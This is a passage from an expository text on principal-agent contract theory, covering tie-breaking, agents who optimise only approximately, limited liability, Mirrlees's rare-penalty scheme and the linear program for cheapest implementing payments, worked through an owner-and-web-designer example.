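The recommendation is also not an enforceable term. The owner could require a careful job in the signed document, but this would have no effect in the model, because neither she nor a court could tell whether the agent had complied. If they could, she would use a forcing contract and there would be no hidden-action problem.

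The recommended action gives the agent no new information, because he already knows everything that bears on his choice. By contrast, a driver may follow a traffic app's advice to leave the motorway because the app has data on a jam that he cannot see. Dütting and colleagues use this point in their 2018 paper to separate contract design from signalling, the study of how a well-informed party can influence others through what it reveals. In a hidden-action contract, the designer is the less informed party, and she influences the agent through payments rather than by changing his beliefs.

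That leaves the recommendation with one possible function, which is to settle what the agent does when he is indifferent.

### What depends on the tie

Under (0, 0, 3), the designer's expected pay is 1.5 for action 2 and 2.5 for action 3, which leaves him 0.5 after costs in both cases. The owner expects 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 from action 2 and 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 from action 3. The difference of 1 is also the difference in welfare between the two actions. The same holds for any tie, because the agent's utility is equal under the tied actions and the principal therefore receives the whole difference in welfare. An agent who breaks ties in the principal's favour thus picks the most efficient of the actions that maximise his own utility.

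Ties of this kind are common because the principal wants to pay as little as possible for the action she has in mind. She lowers the payments until another action becomes equally attractive to the agent or she reaches the lower limit on payments. Carroll shows that, when costlier actions make better outcomes relatively more likely and effort has decreasing returns, an optimal contract for any action except the cheapest leaves the agent indifferent between that action and the next cheaper one.

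Suppose now that the designer breaks ties against the owner. To get action 3, she has to make him strictly prefer it to action 2, which requires

1/6 t_2 + 5/6 t_3 − 2 > 1/2 t_2 + 1/2 t_3 − 1

or t_3 − t_2 > 3. Since t_2 cannot be negative, t_3 must be above 3, and the expected payment for action 3 must be above 2.5. Her profit is therefore below 3.5. With t_3 = 3.06 she gets 3.45, and with t_3 = 3.006 she gets 3.495. She can always do better by moving a little closer to 3, but at 3 itself her profit drops to 2.5. The other actions cannot bring her more than 3, because that is the welfare of action 2 and action 1 produces none. So no contract is optimal, although her profit can come as close to 3.5 as she likes.

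The assumption of favourable tie-breaking hardly matters in practice. If the smallest unit of money is 0.01, the owner pays 3.01 for the best outcome and keeps about 3.49. The assumption mainly simplifies the calculations by leaving out that small extra payment.

The assumption of favourable tie-breaking can look more generous in other cases. If an agent can produce something useful at no cost to himself but is always paid zero, he is indifferent between producing it and idling, so the assumption gives the principal the output for free. This is one reason Carroll has to treat the contract that pays nothing separately in the 2015 paper.

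### Breaking the tie with a small change in pay

The usual defence, which Dütting and colleagues give in a footnote to the 2018 paper, is that a slight change in the payments would make the desired action the agent's only best choice. There is a simple way to construct such a change for any problem with a risk-neutral agent. The principal takes her payment vector t and mixes in a small share ε of the rewards, where ε is between 0 and 1:

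t′ = (1 − ε)t + εr

In effect, she gives the agent a share ε of her profit in every outcome. Let P_i = R_i − T_i be her expected profit from action i under the original payments. Under the new ones, the agent's expected utility from action i is

(1 − ε)T_i + εR_i − c_i = (T_i − c_i) + εP_i

and her own profit is (1 − ε)P_i. The agent now gains ε times whatever each action brings her.

Let i be the action she wants, which is one of the agent's best actions under t. Suppose that under t′ he chooses some action k, which may or may not be i. Since k is a best action under t′,

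(T_k − c_k) + εP_k ≥ (T_i − c_i) + εP_i

But he liked i at least as much as k under the original payments, so T_i − c_i ≥ T_k − c_k. Both inequalities can hold only if P_k ≥ P_i. So if he departs from the recommendation, he chooses an action at least as profitable to her. Her profit under t′ is at least (1 − ε)P_i however he breaks ties, so she loses at most a share ε of the profit she would get under favourable tie-breaking.

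In the running example, with ε = 0.01, the payments become (0, 0.01, 3.04):

| Action | Designer's utility under (0, 0, 3) | Owner's profit under (0, 0, 3) | Designer's utility under (0, 0.01, 3.04) | Owner's profit under (0, 0.01, 3.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.525 | 2.475 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.535 | 3.465 |

The designer now strictly prefers action 3 by 0.01, and the owner gives up 0.035, which is one percent of 3.5. The owner could create the same margin at a cost of 0.025 by raising only the payment for the best outcome, to 3.03, but she would need to know which outcome best separates the tied actions. Mixing in the rewards doesn't require this knowledge.

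The footnote is slightly too strong if read literally. No change in pay can make the designer strictly prefer the fourth option described above, since it is always the average of two others. But one of those two is always at least as profitable to the owner, so she doesn't need to recommend the fourth, and the bound on her profit still holds.

The proof also shows that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so this need not be assumed, provided that the equilibrium specifies his response to every possible contract. The principal can secure (1 − ε) times her best profit for any ε above zero, so she cannot get less than her best profit in equilibrium. To get 3.5 in the example, she must pay 0 for the middle outcome and 3 for the best one, and the designer must choose action 3 even though he is indifferent between it and action 2. This guarantee does not extend to Myerson's wider class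 of problems, where, as Forges and colleagues point out, even a single principal may get less in equilibrium than the best incentive-compatible mechanism would give her.

### What the proof takes for granted

With finitely many actions, the agent always has a best one. If ε is small enough, he still chooses one of the previously tied actions under t′, because every other action was worse by at least some fixed amount. If effort is continuous, the change in pay may shift his effort slightly away from the recommended action, but the bound on profit still holds, provided that he has a best level of effort.

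A more serious assumption is that the principal knows the costs and probabilities. Suppose that a careful job costs the designer 2.05 instead of 2. Under (0, 0, 3) he expects to net 0.45 from it and 0.5 from a routine job, so he does the routine job and the owner gets 2.5. An error of 2.5 percent in one cost reduces her profit by 29 percent. The payments (0, 0.01, 3.04) do not help, because their margin of 0.01 is smaller than the error of 0.05. Dütting and colleagues count this sensitivity among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts in their 2026 survey. To get the careful job in this case, the owner would have to mix in more than 5 percent of the rewards. At 6 percent, the designer would choose the careful job and she would keep 3.29.

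The proof also assumes that the agent finds his best action exactly, even when it is better by only a hundredth. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which concerns long-lived personal AI agents, treats this as something to measure, and its framework includes an elasticity for how far an agent's behaviour responds to the contract.

### Agents who optimise only approximately

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study an agent who may take any action whose expected utility is less than δ below the best. They assume he takes whichever of these actions is worst for the principal. He may not take the best action because he cannot compute it, because he misreads the contract, or because the principal is slightly wrong about him.

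The same mixture of payments and rewards protects her here, but ε can no longer be arbitrarily small. If the agent chooses k instead of i under t′, his utility from k is less than δ below his utility from i. The earlier comparison then gives ε(P_i − P_k) < δ, so action k is less profitable to her than i by at most δ/ε. Her profit is therefore at least

(1 − ε)(P_i − δ/ε)

A small ε gives the agent too little reason to avoid actions that hurt her, and a large one gives away too much of her profit. Bacchiocchi and colleagues scale all rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1, and choosing ε = √δ then balances the two effects. Let V be her best profit when the agent optimises exactly, V(δ) her best profit when he does not, and W* the highest welfare of any action. They prove that

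V − 2√δ + δ ≤ V(δ) ≤ max(0, W* − δ)

The upper bound holds because a principal who earns anything must keep the agent from doing nothing. The agent's best action must give him at least δ more than doing nothing would, so she must leave him at least δ.

Suppose the designer may ignore any difference smaller than 0.07. Dividing all amounts by the highest reward, 7, gives δ = 0.01 and V = 0.5. The lower bound on the owner's profit is then 0.31, or 2.17 in the original units, well below 3.5. The owner can do much better with the contract (0, 0, 3.21). The designer then expects 0.675 from action 3 and 0.605 from action 2, a gap of exactly 0.07, and the owner keeps 3.325. The bound is lower because it must also hold for much less favourable problems. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct examples with many actions in which the owner's best profit comes arbitrarily close to it.

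An optimal contract always exists in their model, even though the agent picks the action that is worst for the principal among those that tempt him. An action exactly δ below his best does not tempt him, so the principal can set the gap at exactly δ. As δ falls to zero, her profit rises continuously to V, which supports favourable tie-breaking as an approximation for an agent who makes only small mistakes. However, her loss may shrink only with the square root of δ, so reducing δ to a hundredth of its size may reduce her loss only to about a tenth.

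They also show that the principal can compute the best contract efficiently. For each pair of the agent's best action and the worst one he might take instead, she solves n + 1 linear programs, where n is the number of actions, and compares the results. The corresponding problem is intractable in general Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds.

The principal can also benefit when the agent tolerates a small loss. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) considers an agent who follows a recommendation as long as he loses no more than δ by it. The payments alone then no longer determine his action, so the recommendation affects what he does even without an exact tie. With such an agent, the principal can secure a fraction of the highest welfare through a contract that pays a fixed share of the reward, and this fraction depends on δ but not on the number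 of actions, n. If the recommended action must be exactly optimal for the agent, the best such contract may secure only about 1/n of that welfare.

Mixing the rewards into a contract that relies on this goodwill can turn it into one that does not. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) shows, by the same algebra as above, that a profit of P becomes at least (1 − √δ)P − (√δ − δ). The second term matters when profits are small. Mixing rewards into a fixed-share contract produces another fixed-share contract, so if the loss were only proportional, fixed-share contracts would not do so much worse with an exactly optimising agent.

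*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) extends the conversion to an agent who makes a series of decisions, with a new contract at each step. The principal mixes a share √δ of the current rewards into every contract. She loses at most (H + 1)√δ over H steps, so the guarantee is useful for a long project only if the agent's errors at each step are very small.

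## Limited liability as a limit on payments

With a risk-neutral agent, a single constraint keeps the principal from the first best:

t_j ≥ 0 for every outcome j

This is the usual form of limited liability, and it applies to each payment separately. The contract (−1, 0, 3) violates it, even though a designer who does a careful job would expect 2.5 and never face the negative payment.

The constraint also does not account for the agent's costs. Under (0, 0, 3), a careful designer whose site earns only 1 receives nothing for work that cost him 2, so he is worse off than if he had refused the contract.

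### Similar limits on pay

Several other limits resemble this one but lead to different contracts. The table gives a best contract for the owner under each of them in the running example.

| Limit | Best contract | Action | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment below 0 | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 3.5 |
| No payment below 1 | (1, 1, 4) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Agent never below 0 after his costs | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
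| No payment below 0 or above 2.5 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| No payment above 2.5, no floor | (0, −0.5, 2.5) | 3 | 4 |

If the agent has savings of A that the principal can take, the floor on payments is −A, and she can recover part of what a sale would have brought her. A legal minimum wage raises the floor above zero. In the lecture notes *EC 2010B*, Powell (2018) distinguishes a liquidity constraint, where the agent does not have the money, from a legal one, where nobody can compel him to pay it. Either may apply to a fruit picker hired once, but Powell finds the legal interpretation more natural when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

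A floor on the agent's utility after costs is more demanding than a floor on payments. To get a careful job, the owner would have to pay at least 2 for either result it can produce and 3 more for the better one. The contract (0, 2, 5) would leave her only 1.5, so she settles for the routine job. *Contractual Design with Correlated Information Under Limited Liability* compares the two kinds of floor when the agent has private information and the principal sees a signal related to it. The first best is unattainable when either floor binds, but the floor on payments binds only if the signal responds too weakly to the agent's type.

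Payments may also have a ceiling. In *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, Kadan and Swinkels (2004) mention firms that will not let sales staff earn more than their supervisors, and Swedish labour law of the 1980s, which set a band of permitted pay for each profession. In the running example, a ceiling of 2.5 does no harm by itself. The careful job requires a gap of 3 between the two payments, and the owner can create it by charging 0.5 for the middle outcome. If there is also a floor of zero, the gap cannot exceed 2.5, so no contract leads to the careful job.

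With one agent, a limit on what the principal can pay caps the payment for each outcome. If she can pay only from the reward, the constraint is t_j ≤ r_j. The contract (0, 0, 3) satisfies this constraint, but the earlier scheme for a risk-averse designer's routine job violates it because it pays 1.05 when the site earns 1. With several agents, a budget limits the sum of their payments, so paying one agent more leaves less for the others.

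### Why the floor can be zero

Suppose that no payment may be lower than m and that the agent's outside option is worth u. Write each payment as t_j = m + s_j, where s_j is the part above the floor, and let S_i be the expected value of that part under action i. The constraints become

- limited liability: s_j ≥ 0
- incentive compatibility: S_i − c_i ≥ S_k − c_k for every action k
- individual rationality: S_i − c_i ≥ u − m

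The floor m cancels out of the incentive constraints because the agent receives it whatever he does. The principal's profit is R_i − S_i − m, and subtracting a constant does not change her ranking of the contracts. A floor of m with an outside option of u is therefore equivalent to a floor of zero with an outside option of u − m. This is why Carroll can set the minimum payment at zero without losing generality.

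With a minimum wage of 1, for example, the owner can solve the problem for a floor of zero and an outside option of −1, which gives (0, 0, 3). Adding 1 to each payment then gives (1, 1, 4). She must still account for this constant when she decides whether to hire anyone. A minimum wage of 4 would turn the profit of 3.5 she makes with a floor of zero into a loss of 0.5.

The shift requires the floor to be the same after every outcome. Kadan and Swinkels give the example of a manager who already holds company stock that the firm cannot take back, so the floor varies with the outcome. Its expected value then depends on the action, and it no longer cancels in the incentive constraint. Instead, it acts like a reduction in the cost of actions that raise the stock price.

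The agent must also be risk-neutral, since an extra unit of pay is worth less to a risk-averse agent when his pay is already high. Kadan and Swinkels study a risk-averse salesperson who earns the minimum wage plus a commission on sales above a threshold. If the firm is paying him just enough to keep him, a rise in the minimum wage raises both the threshold and the commission rate, for a given level of effort. If the firm is paying more than that, the rise increases his pay at every level of sales.

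### When individual rationality is redundant

Suppose that action 1 costs nothing. If action i is incentive compatible and no payment is negative, then

T_i − c_i ≥ T_1 − c_1 = T_1 ≥ 0

If refusing the contract is also worth zero, as in the running example, individual rationality adds no further constraint. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) relies on a "null action" in this way. Carroll's more general condition is that the outside option is worth no more than minus the cost of the least costly action.

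The condition fails if the agent has a good enough job elsewhere, or if even his least costly action under the contract costs him something. Even then, individual rationality may not change the best contract. If the designer could earn 0.3 elsewhere, he would refuse (0, 1, 1), which leaves him nothing after the routine job. But he would accept (0, 0, 3), which leaves him 0.5, so the owner's best contract doesn't change. If he could earn 1, she would have to offer more, such as (0, 0, 3.6), and would keep 3.

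Without a floor on payments, the participation constraint always binds at the optimum. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), the principal observes the path of a dynamic system and tests whether it looks like the result of high or low effort. When she can fine the agent, the participation and incentive compatibility constraints both bind, and the payment after apparent low effort is generally negative. When she cannot, that payment is zero and only incentive compatibility binds. Kadan and Swinkels think the second case describes many chief executives, whose pay is well above what would keep them in the job.

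### Mirrlees's rare punishment

A floor on payments rules out selling the project to the agent. It also rules out a scheme for risk-averse agents, who would refuse to buy the project. Under this scheme, the principal pays a fixed wage except after extremely bad results, when she imposes an enormous penalty. Stole credits the idea to work by James Mirrlees from 1974. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999) gives conditions under which contracts based on outcomes come arbitrarily close to the first best.

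Suppose that output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the agent works or 0 if he shirks. Working lowers his utility by one unit, and his outside option gives him zero utility. He has the risk-averse designer's original utility function, u(w) = 10(1 − e^(−w/10)). If the principal could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed wage of 1.054.

The principal chooses a threshold z and cuts the agent's utility by D if output falls below it. Let p be the probability that output falls below z if the agent works, and q the probability if he shirks.

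1. Shirking raises his expected penalty by D(q − p). This must be at least 1 to make him work, so she sets D = 1/(q − p).
2. An agent who works is sometimes unlucky. His expected loss from the penalty is Dp, which equals 1/(q/p − 1).
3. As the threshold falls, both chances shrink, but p shrinks much faster. For the normal distribution, q/p grows without limit, so the expected loss approaches zero.
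4. To make him sign, the normal wage must give him 1 + Dp units of utility. This approaches 1, so the principal's expected cost approaches 1.054.

| Threshold | Chance of penalty if he works | Chance if he shirks | Normal pay | Pay when punished | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 1.24 | −4.8 | 1.104 |
| −2 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 1.12 | −17.2 | 1.099 |
| −3 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 741 | 1.08 | −43.4 | 1.079 |
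| −4 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 31,600 | 1.06 | −80.7 | 1.064 |

Stole's proof lets effort vary continuously, but it works for the same reason. Far in the tail, a bad result is such strong evidence of low effort that the gain in incentives outweighs the harm from harsh random punishment. The principal can always do slightly better by lowering the threshold and raising the penalty, so no contract is optimal.

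With a floor of zero, the principal can take away no more than the wage itself, so a rare penalty no longer deters shirking. The cheapest scheme with two levels of pay now pays nothing for output below 1.4 and about 4.8 for output above it, at an expected cost of 1.64. This threshold is higher than the average output of an agent who works, so the scheme now pays a bonus for above-average output instead of imposing a rare penalty for low output.

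The floor has this effect only if the agent's utility at the minimum payment is finite, as Kadan and Swinkels assume. With logarithmic utility, a payment close enough to zero makes the agent's utility arbitrarily low, so the principal could use Mirrlees's scheme without ever requiring the agent to pay her. A minimum payment even slightly above zero would prevent this.

Limiting how strong the evidence of shirking can be also rules out the scheme. Grossman and Hart's assumptions do this because there are finitely many outcomes, each possible under every action, so the principal cannot keep choosing rarer outcomes to punish. A cheapest contract then exists, but it may still include a huge penalty for an outcome that almost never happens.

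### From Sappington to computer science

Limits on pay entered the theory partly for a technical reason. Kadan and Swinkels note that Holmstrom's 1979 paper bounded payments above and below to avoid cases without an optimal contract. Sappington's *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent* (1983) studied the limit itself.

In the working-paper version, *Limited Liability Contracts*, both parties are risk-neutral. After signing the contract, the agent alone learns how productive his effort will be, and then decides how much to produce. In Grossman and Hart's model, by contrast, the agent acts before chance determines the outcome.

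Sappington's example has two equally likely states, bad and good. Producing output x costs the agent x² in the bad state and x²/4 in the good one, so the efficient outputs are 1/2 and 2, respectively. A principal who could sell the project would charge 0.625, the whole expected surplus. But in the bad state, the agent can make only 0.25 by producing, so he would rather quit than pay.

If the law lets the agent refuse to take a loss, the principal has to cover his cost in each state. She can still get both efficient outputs by paying 1/4 for the smaller one and 1 + 3/16 for the larger one. The larger output costs the agent 1, but she must add 3/16 because in the good state he could produce the smaller output at a cost of only 1/16 and gain 3/16. Her expected profit is 0.53.

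The principal does better by asking for an output of only 2/7 in the bad state, at a payment of 4/49. Producing the smaller output in the good state would now gain the agent only 3/49, so she needs to pay only 52/49 for the larger output, and her profit rises to 0.57. Sappington proves that, in general, output is efficient in the most productive state and too low in the others, except those so unproductive that the efficient output is zero.

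Sappington considers a floor on the agent's utility instead of on payments, but argues that no court could enforce a utility floor that depended on a state it could not verify. The choice between the two floors matters little in Sappington's model, because an agent who has seen the state can avoid a loss by producing nothing. In the standard model, the agent has already borne the cost of his action when the outcome occurs, so a floor on payments protects him less.

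Carroll's 2015 paper combines "one-sided limited liability" with a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. She gets her best guarantee by paying him a fixed share of output. Without the floor on payments, this result would fail, because she could sell him the project at a price equal to the highest welfare among the actions she knows. Any further actions could only make him more willing to buy, and she would receive the same price regardless.

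Computer scientists adopted the same constraint. Dütting and colleagues (2018) count it as the model's second crucial feature, after the hidden action. Limited liability can determine which problems are hard. *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) studies the gap between the highest possible welfare and what contracts that treat several agents alike can secure. With limited liability, the gap is largest when the agents' chances of success are spread over an exponentially wide range. Without it, differences between the agents help the principal extract the full welfare, and the hardest cases are those with identical agents.

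### Reasons for the floor, and ways round it

The simplest justification for limited liability is that the agent may not have the money to pay. Powell thinks workers' lack of cash is probably one of the main reasons many jobs do not have first-best incentives, since few employees could buy a meaningful share of their firm's profits in advance. Sappington cites legal limits, such as bankruptcy clauses, company charters that limit shareholders' losses to the value of their shares, and terms that allow a party to break a contract. If the agent may leave without penalty once he knows the outcome, no contract can make him pay. Kadan and Swinkels also point to custom, since a new chief executive may earn hundreds of millions if the firm does well but would rarely owe a similar amount if it did badly.

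There is also a modelling reason. Dütting and colleagues say openly in their 2026 survey that the constraint rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions.

Sappington argues that the parties cannot use a bond to avoid the floor on payments if the designer's total resources are smaller than the bond and he cannot insure his income. With a bond, the designer would deposit money when he signs and lose some of it if the site did badly. An outside insurer who sees neither the designer's effort nor the state has no advantage over the principal, so the principal would already have found it worthwhile to provide any insurance that the insurer could profitably sell.

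The same reasoning applies to a loan. Suppose the designer borrows to buy the project and repays the loan from what the site earns. If the site earns 1, the lender gets 1. If it earns 7, the lender can ask for at most 4, because the designer must keep 3 to prefer the careful job. The lender expects to receive 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 4 = 3.5, so he will lend at most 3.5. The owner can then sell the project for 3.5, which is what she gets from (0, 0, 3). A fine is no better, because an agent who cannot post a bond cannot pay a fine.

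Deferred pay is a stronger objection, but the model already includes it for a single project. If the owner promises the designer 3 and withholds it unless the site earns 7, the contract is (0, 0, 3). Deferral helps when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, because the principal can deduct for a bad result from pay in other periods. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) describes a "debt scheme", similar to one by Sylvain Chassang, that reproduces the incentives of a linear contract without negative payments. A floor of zero in every period may therefore overstate the problem in a long relationship. The agent must still be able to wait for his money, and Kadan and Swinkels point out that an employee who cannot borrow needs money to live on until the results are known.

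## Which actions can be implemented, and at what lowest payment

When payments cannot fall below zero, the owner cannot sell the project to the agent, so she must find the best remaining contract. Grossman and Hart's method of finding the cheapest payments for each action still applies, but some actions cannot be implemented however much she is willing to spend.

### Actions that no contract can induce

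An action is implementable if some payment vector makes it incentive compatible. The designer's fourth option, under which the site earns 1 with probability 1/3 and 7 with probability 2/3, shows how an action can fail this test. He could produce the same probabilities by tossing a coin and doing a routine job on heads and a careful job on tails, at an average cost of 1.5. Expected pay depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for the coin toss and the fourth option under every contract, and he prefers whichever has the lower cost.

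Let c be the cost of the fourth option. The agent likes it at least as much as the routine job if (t_3 − t_2)/6 ≥ c − 1, and at least as much as the careful job if (t_3 − t_2)/6 ≤ 2 − c. So t_3 − t_2 must lie between 6(c − 1) and 6(2 − c).

| Cost of the fourth option | Lowest gap that deters the routine job | Highest gap that deters the careful job | Implementable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | No |
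| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | Only with a tie |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | Yes |

If the job being compared with the coin toss costs 1.8, the coin toss is better for the agent by 0.3 under every contract, so one of the two ordinary jobs must be better by at least 0.3. If the job costs 1.5, as it did originally, it and the coin toss are equally good. If it costs 1.4, the payments (0, 0, 3) make the agent strictly prefer it.

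Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991 that a cheaper mixture is the only possible obstacle. Action i is implementable unless there are weights γ_k ≥ 0 on the other actions, adding up to one, such that

Σ_k γ_k q_kj = q_ij for every outcome j, and Σ_k γ_k c_k < c_i

If such a mixture exists, it gives the agent the same expected pay as action i at a lower cost, so some action in the mixture is strictly better for him than i, whatever the contract. The converse is less obvious. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues prove it with linear programming duality, and the argument is short. Write the incentive constraint against each other action k as

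Σ_j (q_ij − q_kj) t_j ≥ c_i − c_k

Suppose no non-negative payments satisfy all these constraints. A standard theorem on linear inequalities then guarantees that the constraints contradict each other when someone multiplies them by suitable weights λ_k ≥ 0 and adds them up. The sum must have a positive right side and no positive coefficient on any payment:

Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k) > 0, and Σ_k λ_k (q_ij − q_kj) ≤ 0 for every outcome j

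The weights cannot all be zero, so dividing each by their total gives weights γ_k that add up to one. The mixture with these weights costs less than c_i on average and makes every outcome at least as likely as action i does. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, they must be equal. The γ_k therefore give the cheaper mixture in the theorem.

The condition does not depend on the principal's rewards, so it can hold even for very expensive actions. No mixture of idling and routine work gives a five-in-six chance of earning 7, so the owner could get the designer to work carefully even if doing so cost him 100. She would have to pay him 297 for the best outcome, which would not be worthwhile for her.

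With only two outcomes, the condition is much more restrictive. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds with probability a² when he exerts a units of effort, where a is between 0 and 1. Half effort succeeds one time in four and costs him 0.5. If he instead exerted full effort one time in four and none otherwise, he would succeed just as often at an average cost of 0.25. No contract can therefore induce half effort, which is why the first-order approach went wrong in that example.

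### Why the floor does not matter here

Limited liability does not change which actions are implementable. If a set of payments makes action i incentive compatible but some of the payments are negative, adding a large enough constant to every payment makes them all non-negative. This does not change the agent's ranking of the actions, and it makes him more willing to accept the contract.

In the running example, adding 4 to each of the sale's payments (−4, −3, 3) gives (0, 1, 7), which is the whole reward. The designer still does the careful job, but the owner now expects to pay 6 and keeps nothing. The action with the highest welfare is always implementable, because an agent who receives the whole reward will choose it. The floor changes only how much the owner must pay for an action, and (0, 1, 7) is far from the cheapest way to get a careful job.

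### The linear program and its dual

With a risk-neutral agent, Grossman and Hart's convex program becomes a linear one. For action i, the principal solves

minimise Σ_j q_ij t_j

subject to

- Σ_j (q_ij − q_kj) t_j ≥ c_i − c_k for every other action k
- t_j ≥ 0 for every outcome j

Individual rationality needs no constraint of its own, because the designer can idle at no cost. For the careful job, the program is to minimise t_2/6 + 5t_3/6 subject to

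- against idling: −t_1 + t_2/6 + 5t_3/6 ≥ 2
- against the routine job: −t_2/3 + t_3/3 ≥ 1

The second constraint means that t_3 must be at least t_2 + 3. The expected payment is then at least t_2/6 + 5(t_2 + 3)/6 = t_2 + 2.5, which is lowest when t_2 = 0. The payments (0, 0, 3) reach this minimum of 2.5 and also satisfy the constraint against idling. The owner could also promise up to 0.5 for outcome 1 without raising the expected payment, because a careful designer never produces that outcome and a payment this small would not tempt him to idle.

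Every linear program has a companion, the dual, which looks for the best proof that the answer cannot be lower. Here it attaches a weight λ_k to each incentive constraint:

maximise Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k)

subject to

- Σ_k λ_k (q_ij − q_kj) ≤ q_ij for every outcome j
- λ_k ≥ 0 for every other action k

Adding up the weighted incentive constraints gives a single inequality. The dual constraints ensure that its left side never exceeds the expected payment, so its right side is a lower bound on that payment. If the action is implementable, the highest such bound equals the lowest expected payment that implements it.

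For the careful job, the dual is to maximise 2λ_1 + λ_2 subject to

- outcome 1: −λ_1 ≤ 0
- outcome 2: λ_1/6 − λ_2/3 ≤ 1/6
- outcome 3: 5λ_1/6 + λ_2/3 ≤ 5/6

The constraint for outcome 3 requires λ_2 ≤ 2.5 − 2.5λ_1, so the objective is at most 2.5 − 0.5λ_1. It reaches its maximum of 2.5 at λ_1 = 0 and λ_2 = 2.5. The expected payment under (0, 0, 3) is also 2.5, so no cheaper contract exists.

Each weight also measures how much the owner's expected payment rises per unit increase in the extra cost of careful work over that alternative. The weight on idling is zero because a designer who faces (0, 0, 3) is not tempted to idle. The weight on the routine job is 2.5, so if a careful job costs 2.05 instead of 2, the owner has to pay 3.15 for the best outcome, and her expected payment rises by 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

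Idling requires no pay. For the routine job, the constraint against idling sets a minimum expected payment of 1, which the payment vectors (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0) all achieve.

| Action | Cheapest payments | Expected payment | Expected reward | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

The owner therefore chooses the careful job and keeps 3.5.

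The principal would earn less if the designer also had the fourth option at a cost of 1.4. Under (0, 0, 3), he would choose that option, and her profit would be 3. To induce the careful job, she would have to pay 3.6 for the best outcome, which would also give her a profit of 3. She does best by inducing the fourth option with (0, 0, 2.4), for a profit of 3.4. Adding an action can thus reduce the principal's profit by making a better action more expensive to induce.

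The procedure solves n linear programs, one for each action, in time polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. Carroll doubts that special algorithms for this purpose are of much practical use, since a real principal can rarely describe her situation accurately enough to give them reliable input. Carroll thinks such models are valuable for the concepts they develop, and that the form of the solution therefore matters more than the numbers.

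### Few outcomes earn anything

The contract (0, 0, 3) pays for one outcome out of three. This reflects a general rule: with n actions, there is always a cheapest contract with at most n − 1 positive payments, however many outcomes there are. (If the participation constraint binds as well, the limit is n.)

Suppose a cheapest contract has n or more positive payments. Because there are only n − 1 incentive constraints, the principal can change these payments in some combination that leaves the left side of every constraint unchanged. Either this combination or its reverse lowers at least one positive payment without raising the expected payment. She continues in that direction until some payment reaches zero, and repeats the process until at most n − 1 positive payments remain.

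The result is useful when there are very many possible outcomes, because it shows that a best contract can still be short. It also makes the model's predictions look odd, since a salesperson with three possible effort levels and a thousand possible sales totals would be paid for at most two of those totals.

### Paying for the best evidence

Which outcomes should earn the money? With two actions the answer is simple. Suppose the principal wants action i and the alternative is a cheaper action k. If she adds one unit to the expected payment for action i by paying more for outcome j, the expected payment for action k rises by q_kj/q_ij. The agent's reason to choose i over k therefore grows by

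1 − q_kj/q_ij

The principal gets the most incentive for her money by paying only for the outcome j with the highest likelihood ratio q_ij/q_kj. Her expected payment is then (c_i − c_k)/(1 − q_kj/q_ij). If she also has to cover the agent's cost, her expected payment is the larger of this amount and c_i.

The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues notes that the rule also applies when there is a third action, as in the running example, that costs nothing and always leads to a separate outcome worth nothing. Each unit of expected pay on the best outcome creates 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units of incentive to do a careful job instead of a routine one. The owner needs one unit of incentive, so she has to spend 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 in expected pay. A unit of expected pay on the middle outcome would create 1 − 3 = −2 units, so paying for that outcome would weaken the incentive.

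With more actions, paying for the outcome that best deters one alternative may do little to deter another. Carroll gives conditions under which this conflict disappears and the principal pays only for the highest outcome. With actions ordered from least to most costly for the agent, Carroll assumes that every outcome is possible under every action, that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds strictly, and that effort has decreasing returns, as defined by the convexity condition that Grossman and Hart's model needs for pay to rise with the outcome.

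Let p_i be the probability of the highest outcome under action i. Carroll's claim is that the cheapest contract for any action except the first pays

(c_i − c_(i−1))/(p_i − p_(i−1))

for the highest outcome and nothing for any other. The proof has two parts.

To show that nothing is cheaper, Carroll considers only the temptation to move one step down. By the monotone likelihood ratio property, a move from action i to action i − 1 reduces the probability of the highest outcome by a larger proportion than that of any other. The expected payment T_(i−1) is therefore at least p_(i−1)/p_i times T_i, for any non-negative payments. Substituting this into the incentive constraint gives

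T_i (1 − p_(i−1)/p_i) ≥ c_i − c_(i−1)

and the proposed contract satisfies this with equality.

Under the proposed contract, the agent does not prefer any other action to i. The step from i − 1 to i raises his expected pay by exactly as much as it raises his cost. Because of decreasing returns, every earlier step raises the probability of the highest outcome by at least as much per unit of cost, so he gains or breaks even by taking it. Every later step raises that probability by no more per unit of cost, so he gains nothing by taking it.

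The formula also works in the running example, where some outcomes are impossible under some actions. The chance of earning 7 is 0, 1/2 and 5/6 under the three actions, and each action costs 1 more than the one before. The formula gives a payment of 1/(1/2) = 2 for a routine job and 1/(1/3) = 3 for a careful one.

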